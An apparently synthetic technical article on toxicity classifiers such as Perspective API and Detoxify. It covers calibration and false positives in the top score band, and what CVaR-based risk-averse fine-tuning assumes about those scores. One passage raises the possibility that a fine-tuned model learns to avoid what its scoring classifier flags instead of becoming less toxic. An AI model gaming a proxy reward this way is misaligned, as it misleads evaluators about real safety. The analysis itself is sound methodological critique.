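# Calibration of toxicity classifiers at the top of their score range

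## What does a toxicity score of 0.9 claim?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Most users interpret the score as the probability that a reader would call the text toxic. News sites use the scores to pick out comments for their moderators, and social scientists use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. Developers of language models use them to clean training data and to steer models away from their worst outputs. Steering depends heavily on scores of 0.9 and above. For example, a method may try to lower the average score of a model's worst-scored outputs, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Such a method can only work as well as high scores track what people find toxic.

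The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw released in 2017. VentureBeat reported that it was handling more than 500 million requests a day by December 2021. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, though the service closes at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that tends to drive people out of a discussion. The service returns separate scores for other attributes, including insult, threat and severe toxicity.

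Researchers who run a classifier on their own machines often use Detoxify, a free Python library from the company Unitary. It offers three models, called original, unbiased and multilingual. The original model, also known as toxic-bert, is based on BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018.

### How votes become a score

The method behind Perspective goes back to a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked at least ten crowdworkers whether each of 115,737 comments from the site's discussion pages contained a personal attack. The workers often disagreed, so the study compared two ways to turn their votes into a training target, using either the share of workers who saw an attack or the majority verdict. If seven out of ten workers saw an attack, the target is 0.7 under the share rule and 1 under the majority rule.

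A model trained on the share of raters who objected to each text predicts the fraction who would object to a new text, while a model trained on the majority's verdict predicts the probability that most raters would object.

Jigsaw trains Perspective on the share of raters who judged each comment toxic. According to Perspective's documentation, which ModsysML's *Google* page reproduces, between three and ten raters judge each comment, and six toxic votes out of ten become a label of 0.6. The comments come from forums such as Wikipedia and The New York Times. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (*A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022) used 38 million labelled records, most of them English, for the multilingual version that went live in December 2021.

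Detoxify uses both labelling rules across its models. Unitary trained each model on data from one of three public Jigsaw competitions. The first competition, which supplied the data for toxic-bert, used Wikipedia comments labelled 0 or 1 by the majority of annotators, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. The second used Civil Comments, an archive from a commenting platform. TensorFlow defines the label there as the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic.

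Around 0.9, it matters whether a model was trained to predict the share of readers who call a text toxic or whether a majority do. Suppose three in four readers would call a certain text toxic. If ten readers picked at random vote on it, at least six will call it toxic about 92% of the time. A perfect model trained on shares would score the text 0.75, and a perfect model trained on majorities would score it 0.92. Both scores would be correct, but only the second is above 0.9.

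Inside the classifier, the computation ends in an unbounded number z, the logit. A function called the sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99. During training the model adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a text with target y and score s is

−[ y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s) ].

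For a group of texts that the model cannot distinguish, with a shared score s and an average target q, the average loss is −[ q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s) ], which is lowest when s = q. The loss therefore pushes the score towards the average of the raters' votes or, if the labels are majority votes, towards the fraction of texts that a majority rated toxic. The formula has no term for how much harm a text does.

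### Calibration, ranking and precision

A classifier is calibrated when its scores agree with frequencies. In symbols, with S for the score and Y = 1 for a text that human raters judge toxic:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s.

If a classifier is calibrated, about 90% of the texts it scores at about 0.9 should be toxic. (When the score predicts the share of raters who call a text toxic, Y is the vote of one rater picked at random.) A reliability table compares the scores with the observed frequencies. The table below does this for two invented classifiers, A and B, which sort the same 10,000 texts into the same four groups and rank the groups in the same order, but give them different scores.

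| Texts in the group | Toxic according to raters | Share toxic | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Classifier A is calibrated. Classifier B is not: of the texts to which it gives 0.9, only 60% are toxic.

The usual measure of a classifier's quality, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), does not measure calibration. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains that AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A value of 1 means perfect order, and guessing would give 0.5. A and B both have an AUC of about 0.85 (counting ties as half) because AUC depends only on the order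 of the scores. Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change the AUC.

Precision, the share of texts above a given score that raters judge toxic, does distinguish A from B. At 0.9 and above, A has a precision of 90%, and B, which puts 500 texts there, has 66%. A calibrated classifier's precision above a threshold equals its average score there, so it cannot fall below the threshold. But a classifier can meet this condition without being calibrated. If 95 of 100 texts scored 0.91 are toxic, and 85 of 100 texts scored 0.99 are toxic, precision across the band is 90%, even though the texts with the higher score are less likely to be toxic.

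Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of toxic texts in the whole collection. In the invented table it is 7.9%, close to the 8% that Borkan and colleagues report for 1.8 million real comments. Wulczyn and colleagues found attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments, but in 16.9% of comments by users the site had blocked for such attacks. Suppose a threshold catches half of all attacks and wrongly flags one harmless comment in 200. About 95% of the comments it flags would be real attacks among the blocked users' comments, but only about 48% among the random ones. AUC would be the same for both groups if attacks had the same distribution of scores in each group, and harmless comments did too.

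Calibration depends on the base rate of attacks, so a score can be calibrated only for a particular collection of texts. Wulczyn and colleagues trained on both samples together, and 11.7% of the comments in this mixture were attacks by majority vote. If a majority-trained model is calibrated on the mixture, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the comment is an attack. The base rate among random comments is 0.9%. Assuming again that attacks look alike in both samples, this lower rate cuts the odds by a factor of about 15, and the same score then means a probability near 38%.

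Measurements on real tweets also show good ranking with poor calibration. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, studied tweets to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective's score range, and had five trained annotators label them. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, but a score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that the majority of annotators called the tweet toxic.

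The raw counts show an even larger gap. If calibrated scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 500 of the 1,000 tweets would be toxic, but individual annotators found between 12 and 103. Checking a share of readers against a majority vote doesn't explain the gap. If seven readers in ten objected to each of a set of tweets, panels of five would find a toxic majority in about 84% of them, which is even further from the measured 0.2. The annotators' counts varied widely even though they all had weeks of training and worked from the same definition, so whether "nine readers in ten" would find a tweet toxic depends a good deal on which readers are asked.

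Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, found an error in the same direction in comments on news stories. Five crowdworkers labelled each of about 3,460 comments from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. On all three platforms, Perspective's scores were higher across the whole range than the share of comments that a majority of labellers judged toxic. The gap varied by platform, and a comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two. It also varied over time, because in May 2022 Perspective began to return much lower scores for many of the same comments. Wu and Resnick fitted one smooth curve per platform to all the scores at once, so their result is probably more reliable for the middle of the range than for the top band.

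A classifier with a high AUC on one kind of text can have a much lower AUC on another. The larger of the new Perspective models that Lees and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.977 on English comments from the service's own traffic, but only 0.607 on covert toxicity, such as microaggressions, even after further training on that task.

### Probability and severity

People read a score of 0.9 in at least three ways: that nine in ten readers would object to the text, that there is a 90% chance the text is toxic, or that the text is very harmful.

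Perspective's documentation supports reading a score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. In a passage that a user quoted on Detoxify's GitHub page, the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight in ten people would find it toxic. The reply on the same page describes Detoxify's scores as similar probabilities, not as measures of how toxic a comment is.

Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman told VentureBeat in 2021 that Perspective scores "already represent probabilities", and that very high and very low scores can count as high confidence and middling ones as low confidence. This is not quite right for a model trained on the share of raters who found each text toxic. A score of 0.5 may be a confident forecast that readers will split evenly, or it may reflect a text that the model handles badly.

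A score of 0.9 is still ambiguous. Among 100 texts with that score, nine readers in ten might object to each text, or every reader might object to 90 of them and none to the other ten. The scores are perfectly calibrated to readers' votes in both cases, but in the second, the ten texts that nobody objects to are false positives. Calibration is a property of groups of texts, so it cannot guarantee that nine readers in ten would object to any particular one.

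Reading the score as a measure of harm is much harder to justify. Borkan and colleagues describe a labelling process in which annotators could choose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". But the toxicity label in Civil Comments is a fraction of annotators, so a vote for "Very Toxic" counts the same as a vote for "Toxic". A mild insult that 19 in 20 annotators recognise as rude should therefore score 0.95, while a veiled threat that only 12 in 20 take seriously, because the rest think it is a joke, should score 0.6, regardless of how it would affect the person who received it.

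Published examples also show milder comments scoring higher than more severe ones. In Protecto's *Toxicity Score Examples*, a software vendor's guide to setting thresholds, "You're really dumb, aren't you?" gets a toxicity score of 0.96, while "If you make this mistake again, I will kill you" gets 0.83. On a separate threat score, the death threat gets 0.81 and the insult gets 0.00. The guide does not name its classifier. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online* gives a similar pair for Detoxify: "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, and the claim that women are less clever than men scores 91.41%. The essay remark's score is probably also too high, since it is hard to believe that nearly every reader would object to it.

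Wulczyn and colleagues preferred to use the share of annotators who condemn a comment, partly because a comment that all of them condemn is probably different in nature from one that 60% condemn. Over the whole range that seems right, because gross abuse draws wide agreement and harmless text draws almost no complaints. But once nearly everyone objects to a text, the share can hardly rise further, while the harm still can, so the link between score and severity is likely to be weakest in the top band. Vidgen and colleagues warn more generally against assuming that a doubled score means the abuse is twice as strong.

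Measuring severity requires asking raters a different question. For a later competition on severity, Jigsaw showed raters two comments at a time and asked which was more toxic.

### Where users draw the line

In practice, most clients pick a threshold and act on whatever scores above it, rather than using the score as a probability. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most clients, including The New York Times, set the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. Coral's commenting software, Talk, uses 0.8 by default. Jigsaw has adjusted its scores so that 0.8 remains a useful threshold across model versions. The suggested starting point on Detoxify's GitHub page is 0.7.

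Perspective's documentation, in the copy that ModsysML hosts, recommends higher thresholds for some uses. It recommends that social scientists try 0.7 or 0.9, and that machine-learning researchers who filter training data use 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. For a platform with few moderators, it proposes publishing everything below 0.9 and holding the rest for a person to check. It also advises against fully automated moderation because the models will always make some mistakes and people need a way to catch them.

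## What does a tail objective assume about the highest scores?

A moderator who reviews high-scoring comments can catch the classifier's mistakes, but usually nobody catches them when a program trains a language model on the same scores. The program generates a batch of texts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the highest-scoring texts less likely. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and mistakes in the scores affect the adjustment each time.

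### CVaR and its gradient

Reinforcement learning for language models usually tries to raise a model's average reward. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that good outputs can then offset bad ones, so a model may improve on average while its worst outputs stay as bad as before. CVaR avoids this by averaging over the tail alone. Let S be the toxicity score of an output, and let q be the threshold that a fraction α of the outputs reach or exceed. Then

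CVaR_α(S) = E[S | S ≥ q],

which is the average score of the worst fraction α. Suppose a model writes ten texts, with scores of 0.95, 0.40, 0.05 and seven times 0.01. The plain average is 0.147. CVaR is 0.675 at α = 0.2 and 0.95 at α = 0.1.

To lower CVaR, a training method needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise CVaR fastest. The derivation starts from another formula for the same quantity:

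CVaR_α(S) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(S − η, 0)] }.

The minimum lies at η = q. A small change in η makes no difference there, so the derivation can hold η fixed at q. The model's parameters θ then matter only through π_θ(y), the probability that the model writes the text y. A standard identity turns the derivative of an average over texts into an average that contains the derivative of log π_θ(y), and the result is

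∇CVaR_α(S) = (1/α) E[ max(S − q, 0) ∇ log π_θ(y) ].

For a batch of B texts, the estimate is

(1/(αB)) Σ (S_i − q) ∇ log π_θ(y_i),

where the sum runs over the texts with scores of at least q. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which makes these texts less likely. The further a text's score lies above q, the harder the push. A text exactly at q gets no push, and neither does any text below it.

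### Two methods that train on the tail

Chaudhary and colleagues added CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a language model to earn high rewards from a second model that stands in for human judgement. They call their method risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). In the toxicity experiments the second model was toxic-bert, so the reward's only human input was the old labels on Wikipedia comments.

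In one experiment, Jigsaw-Gen, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on non-toxic comments. In each of 288 rounds, they gave the model the openings of 128 Wikipedia comments, each at most eight tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and had it generate up to 32 more. The reward was toxic-bert's score for the text with the sign reversed, so less toxic texts received higher rewards. The program then updated GPT-2 on only the texts with the lowest rewards, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

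The program kept fewer texts as training went on. For the first 30 rounds it kept all 128 in the batch, because a model that trains only on failures has no examples of success to learn from. The number then fell steadily, reaching 77 in round 152. From round 274 onwards the program kept only 26, the worst fifth of the batch (α = 0.2), so GPT-2 trained at the chosen risk level for only the last 15 rounds. Over the whole run, the program kept about 62% of the texts.

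A second experiment took its prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 100,000 sentence openings drawn from web pages. The table gives the average rewards in both experiments and converts them to toxicity scores.

| Model | Reward, Jigsaw-Gen | As a score | Reward, RealToxicityPrompts-Gen | As a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.66 | 0.16 |
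| GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 0.53 | 0.37 | 1.15 | 0.24 |
| RLHF | 1.69 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.07 |
| RA-RLHF | 2.06 | 0.11 | 2.83 | 0.06 |

The conversion assumes that the rewards are logits with the sign reversed. This seems right because the rewards fall well outside the range from 0 to 1 (one prompt earned −3.60), and the toxic-bert specification in Chaudhary and colleagues' paper ends in a linear layer with no sigmoid after it. If so, RA-RLHF lowers the odds of toxicity relative to ordinary RLHF by about 30% on Jigsaw-Gen and 24% on RealToxicityPrompts-Gen. Each converted figure is the score that corresponds to the average logit, which is not quite the same as the average score.

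These averages cover the model's outputs for what the paper calls tail prompts, meaning prompts with a reward of +5 or less, so none of them is a CVaR. If rewards are logits, this "tail" is very wide, because it includes every prompt with a toxicity score above about 0.007. RA-RLHF's gain over RLHF also extended beyond the tail. In one run on RealToxicityPrompts-Gen, the gain was 0.39 on the tail prompts and 0.29 on all test prompts together.

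A larger problem is that toxic-bert supplied both the training reward and the test results. A higher reward may mean that the model writes text that is less toxic, or that it has learned to avoid whatever toxic-bert scores highly, and the test cannot distinguish between these. The researchers also measured vocabulary variety and output length, which helps to rule out crude tricks such as repeating one cheerful word, but they report no human ratings of toxicity. Jigsaw-Gen also suits toxic-bert unusually well, since its prompts come from the same competition data on which Unitary trained the classifier.

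Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose the risk level after training. For the toxicity task they, too, use toxic-bert for both training and testing, but they pass its output through the sigmoid first, so the reward lies between −1 and 0. RA-RLHF pools the outputs for many prompts and keeps the worst as its tail, whereas Liu and colleagues test a model by generating 64 continuations for each prompt and averaging the worst of those (13 at α = 0.2).

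The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small open model. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, its worst fifth had an average score of 0.46 before training and 0.105 afterwards. RA-RLHF with α = 0.1 also reached 0.105, while RA-RLHF with α = 0.9, which is close to training on the plain average, reached only 0.29. So training on the tail improves it, at least according to toxic-bert scores.

Liu and colleagues also had a different scorer, Google's language model Gemma 4, rate the outputs for safety from 0 to 10. At α = 0.2, the untrained model won none of the comparisons with the trained one, which makes it unlikely that the whole improvement is a quirk of toxic-bert. But the check compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how many texts in the tail belonged there. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

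Risk-averse training does not have to use a toxicity classifier. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, applies a measure of risk to how far the model drifts from its starting point. The difficulties below arise when training uses a classifier's scores to determine which outputs are worst.

### Ranking, probabilities and distances

Tail training can make weaker or stronger assumptions about a classifier's scores. At a minimum, it assumes that the scores rank texts correctly. A stronger assumption is that the scores are accurate probabilities, and the strongest is that the distances between them measure differences in harm.

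Selecting the tail requires only a ranking that places the worst texts above the cut, and their order within the tail makes no difference. Chaudhary and colleagues note that toxic-bert has an AUC of 0.98 on the competition data, but an AUC is an average over all pairs of one toxic and one harmless text, and a small tail depends on very few of them. A batch of 200 texts, ten of them toxic, contains 1,900 such pairs. If three harmless texts outrank all ten toxic ones, only 30 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is still 0.98, but three of the four texts in the tail at α = 0.02 are false positives.

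The classifier may also rank texts less accurately when a model wrote them. Classifiers such as toxic-bert and Perspective were trained on comments that people wrote, but tail training applies them to a model's output. RealToxicityPrompts reports that the correlation between Perspective's scores and the judgements of three of the paper's authors was 0.83 on 100 web documents and 0.65 on 100 texts from GPT-2.

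Someone who reads CVaR as a level of risk, for instance to check a model against a fixed safety limit, needs the classifier's scores to be correct probabilities. If the classifier is calibrated on the model's outputs, the average score in the tail equals the share of toxic texts there. Without calibration, a fall in CVaR from 0.46 to 0.105 still means that the scores went down, but the two figures are not rates of toxic text.

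Even calibrated scores can understate the tail. Suppose one output in ten is toxic and a classifier gives every output a score of 0.1. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, and at α = 0.1 the CVaR of its scores is 0.1. But if people rated the outputs, the worst tenth would all be toxic, and the CVaR of their ratings would be 1. Calibration makes the average score accurate for the texts that the scores select, but it doesn't guarantee that those are the worst texts.

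The gradient requires the strongest assumption, because it weights each text by S − q. These weights are right only if a text twice as far above the threshold is worse by twice as much. RA-RLHF still depends on distances between scores, even though it drops the factor S − q and keeps only the lowest-reward texts. PPO compares each reward with a trained predictor's estimate of it, so the size of the reward affects the update.

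The two methods also measure toxicity on different scales, even though both use toxic-bert. If the reward is the score, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 counts a tenth as much as the step from 0.90 to 0.99. If the reward is the logit, the two steps count almost equally (2.3 and 2.4). The score and the logit rank texts in the same order, but at most one of them can be proportional to harm. Probably neither is, since toxic-bert's training labels record only whether a comment was toxic.

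### How errors concentrate

A small α magnifies the effect of errors in the scores. In an ordinary average over a batch of B texts, each text has a weight of 1/B. CVaR averages over only αB texts, so each has a weight of 1/(αB), 1/α times as much. In a batch of 200 texts with α = 0.1, the tail contains 20 texts. If eight of these are false positives, they make up 4% of the batch but have 40% of the weight in the update.

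That calculation gives every text in the tail the same weight. With the weights from the gradient, the false positives' share can be much larger, because they may have very high scores. Suppose the threshold q is 0.90, the eight false positives score 0.99, and the twelve toxic texts score 0.93. The false positives are 0.09 above the threshold and the toxic texts are 0.03 above it, so the false positives get 67% of the total weight. If the distances are measured in logits instead, they get about 80%.

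Liu and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. If two sets of outcomes differ by an average of ε per text, their CVaRs differ by at most ε/α. They use this limit to compare a model's behaviour at different risk levels, but it also applies to the gap between a classifier's scores and human ratings. At α = 0.1, an average error of 0.02 per text can shift CVaR by up to 0.2, even though an error that small would hardly show in a standard accuracy test.

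False positives take up places in the tail, and in doing so they can push toxic texts out of it. Those texts then have no effect on the update. They also distort any attempt to audit the tail. Let H be the harm of a text according to human raters, and let T be the fraction α of texts that the classifier's scores select. For any number η,

average of H over T = η + average of (H − η) over T ≤ η + (1/α) E[max(H − η, 0)].

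The inequality holds because neither replacing negative values with zero nor adding the texts outside T can lower the sum. The smallest possible value of the right-hand side is the true CVaR, CVaR_α(H), so the human-rated harm of the selected tail can never exceed it. The two are equal only if the texts selected by score are as harmful as the worst fraction α.

In the batch of 200, let H be 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one. The selected tail contains 12 toxic texts out of 20, so its human-rated harm is 0.6. If the rest of the batch is harmless, the true CVaR is also 0.6. But if eight more toxic texts lie below the cut, the true worst tenth is entirely toxic and the true CVaR is 1. Raters who read only the selected texts would report 0.6 in both cases. To find the missed harm, they would have to read some of the texts below the cut.

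The average of the classifier's own scores has no such guarantee and can be too high or too low. In the example it is about 0.95, which is far too high if the true CVaR is 0.6 and slightly too low if it is 1.

### Does the tail reach 0.9?

Errors in the top band affect tail training only if some of the texts in the tail score in that band. The tail may contain no such texts, because α sets how many texts it contains, whatever their scores.

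For a modern chat model, the tail can fall far below 0.9. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes a pilot in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct completed 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and Detoxify's original model scored the completions. The average score was 0.0027, and the highest-scoring tenth averaged 0.021. Those 200 scores add up to about 4.1, so at most four of the 2,000 completions can have reached 0.9.

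If the scores were calibrated, about 2% of the texts in this tail would be toxic. A method that gives every text in the tail the same weight would use about 98% of its update on harmless text, even with a perfect classifier. Weighting by the distance between scores would help, since the few high-scoring texts would dominate. Weighting by logits would help much less, because lowering a harmless text's score from 0.01 to 0.001 would earn almost as much reward as lowering a toxic text's score from 0.99 to 0.90.

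Pythia-70M, the untrained model that Liu and colleagues started from, has a much worse tail, but the tail averages 0.46, so at most about half of its texts can have scored in the top band, 0.9 or more. The worst two-fifths of the model's outputs average 0.44, so the fifth just outside the tail must average about 0.42, only slightly less than the tail. Fairly small scoring errors could therefore change which texts end up in the tail. After training, the worst fifth averages 0.105, so at most 12% of it can be in the top band. Successful training moves the tail out of the top band, and the accuracy of the lower scores then matters more.

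The tail does reach 0.9 in several settings, one of which is a very small α. When Zhou ran the larger chat model Mistral-Nemo on 30,000 prompts, 14% of its worst 1% scored above 0.9. That is about 42 texts, or 0.14% of the total, so α would have to be about 0.0014 for the whole tail to score above 0.9. At that rate, only about one such text would appear in every five or six batches of 128. Liu and colleagues find no accepted procedure for choosing α, but they cite values from 0.1 down to 0.01 as standard in energy planning. Even at 0.01, most of Mistral-Nemo's tail would score below 0.9.

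Outputs can also reach the top band because their prompts are provocative. Chaudhary and colleagues used toxic comments for 30% of their Jigsaw-Gen training examples. RA-RLHF keeps only 20% of examples at the end of training, so continuations of toxic comments could fill the whole tail. In one printed example, the prompt begins with the heading "Crap Article", and the model trained with ordinary RLHF continues by calling the article rubbish. The output receives a reward of −2.49, which corresponds to a toxicity score of 0.92 if rewards are logits. Many readers would find the remark rude, but it is much milder than the rare, severe harm that tail training is meant to prevent.

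The choice of language model and the number of samples also matter. Gehman and colleagues measured both effects with a statistic called Expected Maximum Toxicity. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations, scored them with Perspective, and took the highest score, then averaged these maxima over all prompts. The highest of 25 scores is the worst 4% of the sample, so the statistic resembles CVaR at α = 0.04 for each prompt. By the argument about selected tails above, it cannot exceed that CVaR on average.

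For GPT-2, the result was 0.75 on toxic prompts (those scoring at least 0.5) and 0.51 on the rest. After further training on toxic web text, these figures rose to 0.85 and 0.69.

| Model and prompts | What the figure averages | Scorer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RealToxicityPrompts | Worst tenth of all outputs | Detoxify | 0.02 |
| Pythia-70M after tail training, RealToxicityPrompts | Worst fifth for each prompt | toxic-bert | 0.105 |
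| Pythia-70M before tail training, RealToxicityPrompts | Worst fifth for each prompt | toxic-bert | 0.46 |
| GPT-2, non-toxic prompts | Highest of 25 for each prompt | Perspective | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, toxic prompts | Highest of 25 for each prompt | Perspective | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 after training on toxic text, toxic prompts | Highest of 25 for each prompt | Perspective | 0.85 |

None of these averages reaches 0.9, but individual prompts can differ widely. For GPT-2 on toxic prompts, the maxima average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so many of them probably lie in the top band. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts for which every model they tested, including the versions they tried to detoxify, produced at least one output with a score of 0.9.

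With enough samples, even harmless prompts lead to high scores. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model from Google, generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. Even when a prompt had a low toxicity score, Perspective was very likely to rate at least one of the 25 as something most people would call toxic. Gehman and colleagues tested five models without prompts, and for most of them the expected maximum score passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

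A maximum over many samples is also very sensitive to false positives. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier scores one in every 1,000 of its texts above 0.9. The chance of finding at least one such text is 2.5% among 25 samples and 63% among 1,000. The more samples a test takes, the more likely its highest score is a classifier error.

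## How often are the highest-scored texts false positives?

In several studies, people read the texts that a classifier marked as toxic or scored highest. They rejected 3.5% of the toxic labels in one study and nearly all of them in another. Most of this variation seems to come from how common toxic text was in each collection and what the readers counted as toxic.

### High scores after detoxification

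In the check most relevant to tail training, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021) tried three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. The first was to remove training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. The second was to filter outputs. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping as soon as a separate BERT-based classifier scored one below 0.01. The third was PPLM, which steers a model's internal activations towards text that a small toxicity predictor rates as harmless.

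For 44% of non-toxic prompts, at least one of the untreated model's 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5. Using all three methods together reduced this to 1%. Welbl and colleagues doubted that an imperfect classifier could still measure progress at such low levels, so they turned to human raters.

The researchers prepared 300 texts for each version of the model. A random sample would have contained very few high scores, so they took 15% of the texts from those where the prompt and continuation together scored at least 0.75, and another 15% from those scoring between 0.5 and 0.75. At least three annotators rated each text, reading the prompt but judging only what the continuation added to it. The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers and averaged the rest, counting "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. This gives the share of raters who called the continuation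 toxic, which should match the average Perspective score if Perspective is calibrated.

For the untreated model, human toxicity ratings rose with the Perspective score. In DeepMind's summary of the work, Welbl and colleagues show that this changed after detoxification. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, stronger detoxification brought the average human rating almost to zero, while the average Perspective score stayed near 0.85. Most of the high-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models were false positives. Examples with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 include a description of a Belgian-style ale, a passage about salmon and an advertisement for double bass lessons. Mentions of identity groups were unusually common among the false positives.

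Within the high range, the scores also stopped tracking human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations between Perspective's scores and human ratings for texts that scored 0.75 or more. A correlation of 1 means both put the texts in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Prompts | Untreated model | Model trained on the most strictly filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.65 | 0.13 |
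| Non-toxic | −0.11 | −0.33 |

Each figure is probably based on a few dozen texts at most, so the negative values may be due to chance. But for non-toxic prompts, there is no sign that texts with higher scores within this range were more toxic, even for the untreated model.

The small samples also limit the main result. Fifteen per cent of 300 is 45 texts, and the version that combined all three methods had only three texts in the top range. Even if raters judged all three harmless, the true precision could be as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Support for the result comes from the trend across the other versions, which had more texts.

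Unclear instructions are unlikely to explain the trend, because annotators worked from the same instructions for every version of the model. They disagreed about sarcasm, quotations of toxic text and news reports of violence, and their overall agreement was only fair (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect). But ambiguity alone would not make ratings fall as the interventions got stronger.

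Detoxification did work on average, since the average human toxicity rating of all outputs fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score across the versions. Average Perspective scores therefore still indicated which model was more toxic, even when individual scores no longer identified the toxic texts of a detoxified model.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this design in full. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) comes closest. It detoxified Qwen2-7B, an open language model, by editing some of its weights. A safety classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe, and two annotators then also labelled every response. The table shows how many responses the classifier and the annotators each labelled unsafe.

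| Language | Classifier, before | Annotators, before | Classifier, after | Annotators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84 | 88 | 7 | 3 |
| Chinese | 86 | 90 | 5 | 3 |

After the edit, at least four of the seven flagged English responses must be false positives, so precision is at most 43%. The classifier and the annotators agreed on 96% of English responses both before and after the edit, and the researchers concluded that their evaluation was reliable. That conclusion is fair for the overall rate of unsafe responses, but the agreement rate is weak evidence about the flagged responses, because nearly all of the agreement after the edit is on safe ones. Because the counts are tiny and a yes-or-no safety label is not a toxicity score, this finding supports the direction of the 2021 result but not its size.

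### A threshold sweep on Reddit

Human comments give a more direct test of the 0.9 cut. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) needed a threshold that would find abusive accounts in a collection of 2.2 billion comments. They took a public dataset of 16,000 Reddit comments, each rated by five people on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "very toxic", and counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". They then tried thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, for each of Perspective's attributes.

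The table shows the results at 0.9. The study reports precision and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of toxic comments caught. The last column follows from those two figures.

| Perspective attribute | Precision at 0.9 | F1 | Share of toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 0.75 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Identity attack | 0.62 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Insult | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6% |
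| Toxicity | 0.51 | 0.24 | 16% |
| Threat | 0.43 | 0.06 | 3% |

By this standard, about half of the comments with a toxicity score above 0.9 were false positives. If the score were calibrated, at most 10% would have been. Only the severe toxicity score reached a precision of 0.75, and it missed about 99% of the toxic comments.

Precision on a random sample of Reddit comments would probably be lower, because the dataset contains a smaller share of harmless comments than Reddit does. But the test may also understate precision, because its standard for toxicity is stricter than Perspective's own definition, which includes plain rudeness. A comment counted as harmless even if all five raters placed it one step above "not at all toxic". Some of the false positives may therefore be mildly rude comments that Perspective was right to flag as rude, though a score above 0.9 would still mislead anyone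 looking for serious abuse.

Kumar and colleagues also found that many high-scoring comments were sexually explicit and came from adult communities, where such talk is consensual and often invited. They removed those communities, which accounted for 3.6% of all comments, so their later precision figures exclude a known source of false positives.

### The same classifier at different base rates

Detoxified models and Reddit users differ in how often they produce toxic text, and precision depends on the base rate, as the Wikipedia comments showed. Let π be the base rate, t the share of toxic texts that land in the top band, and f the share of harmless texts that land there. Then

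precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

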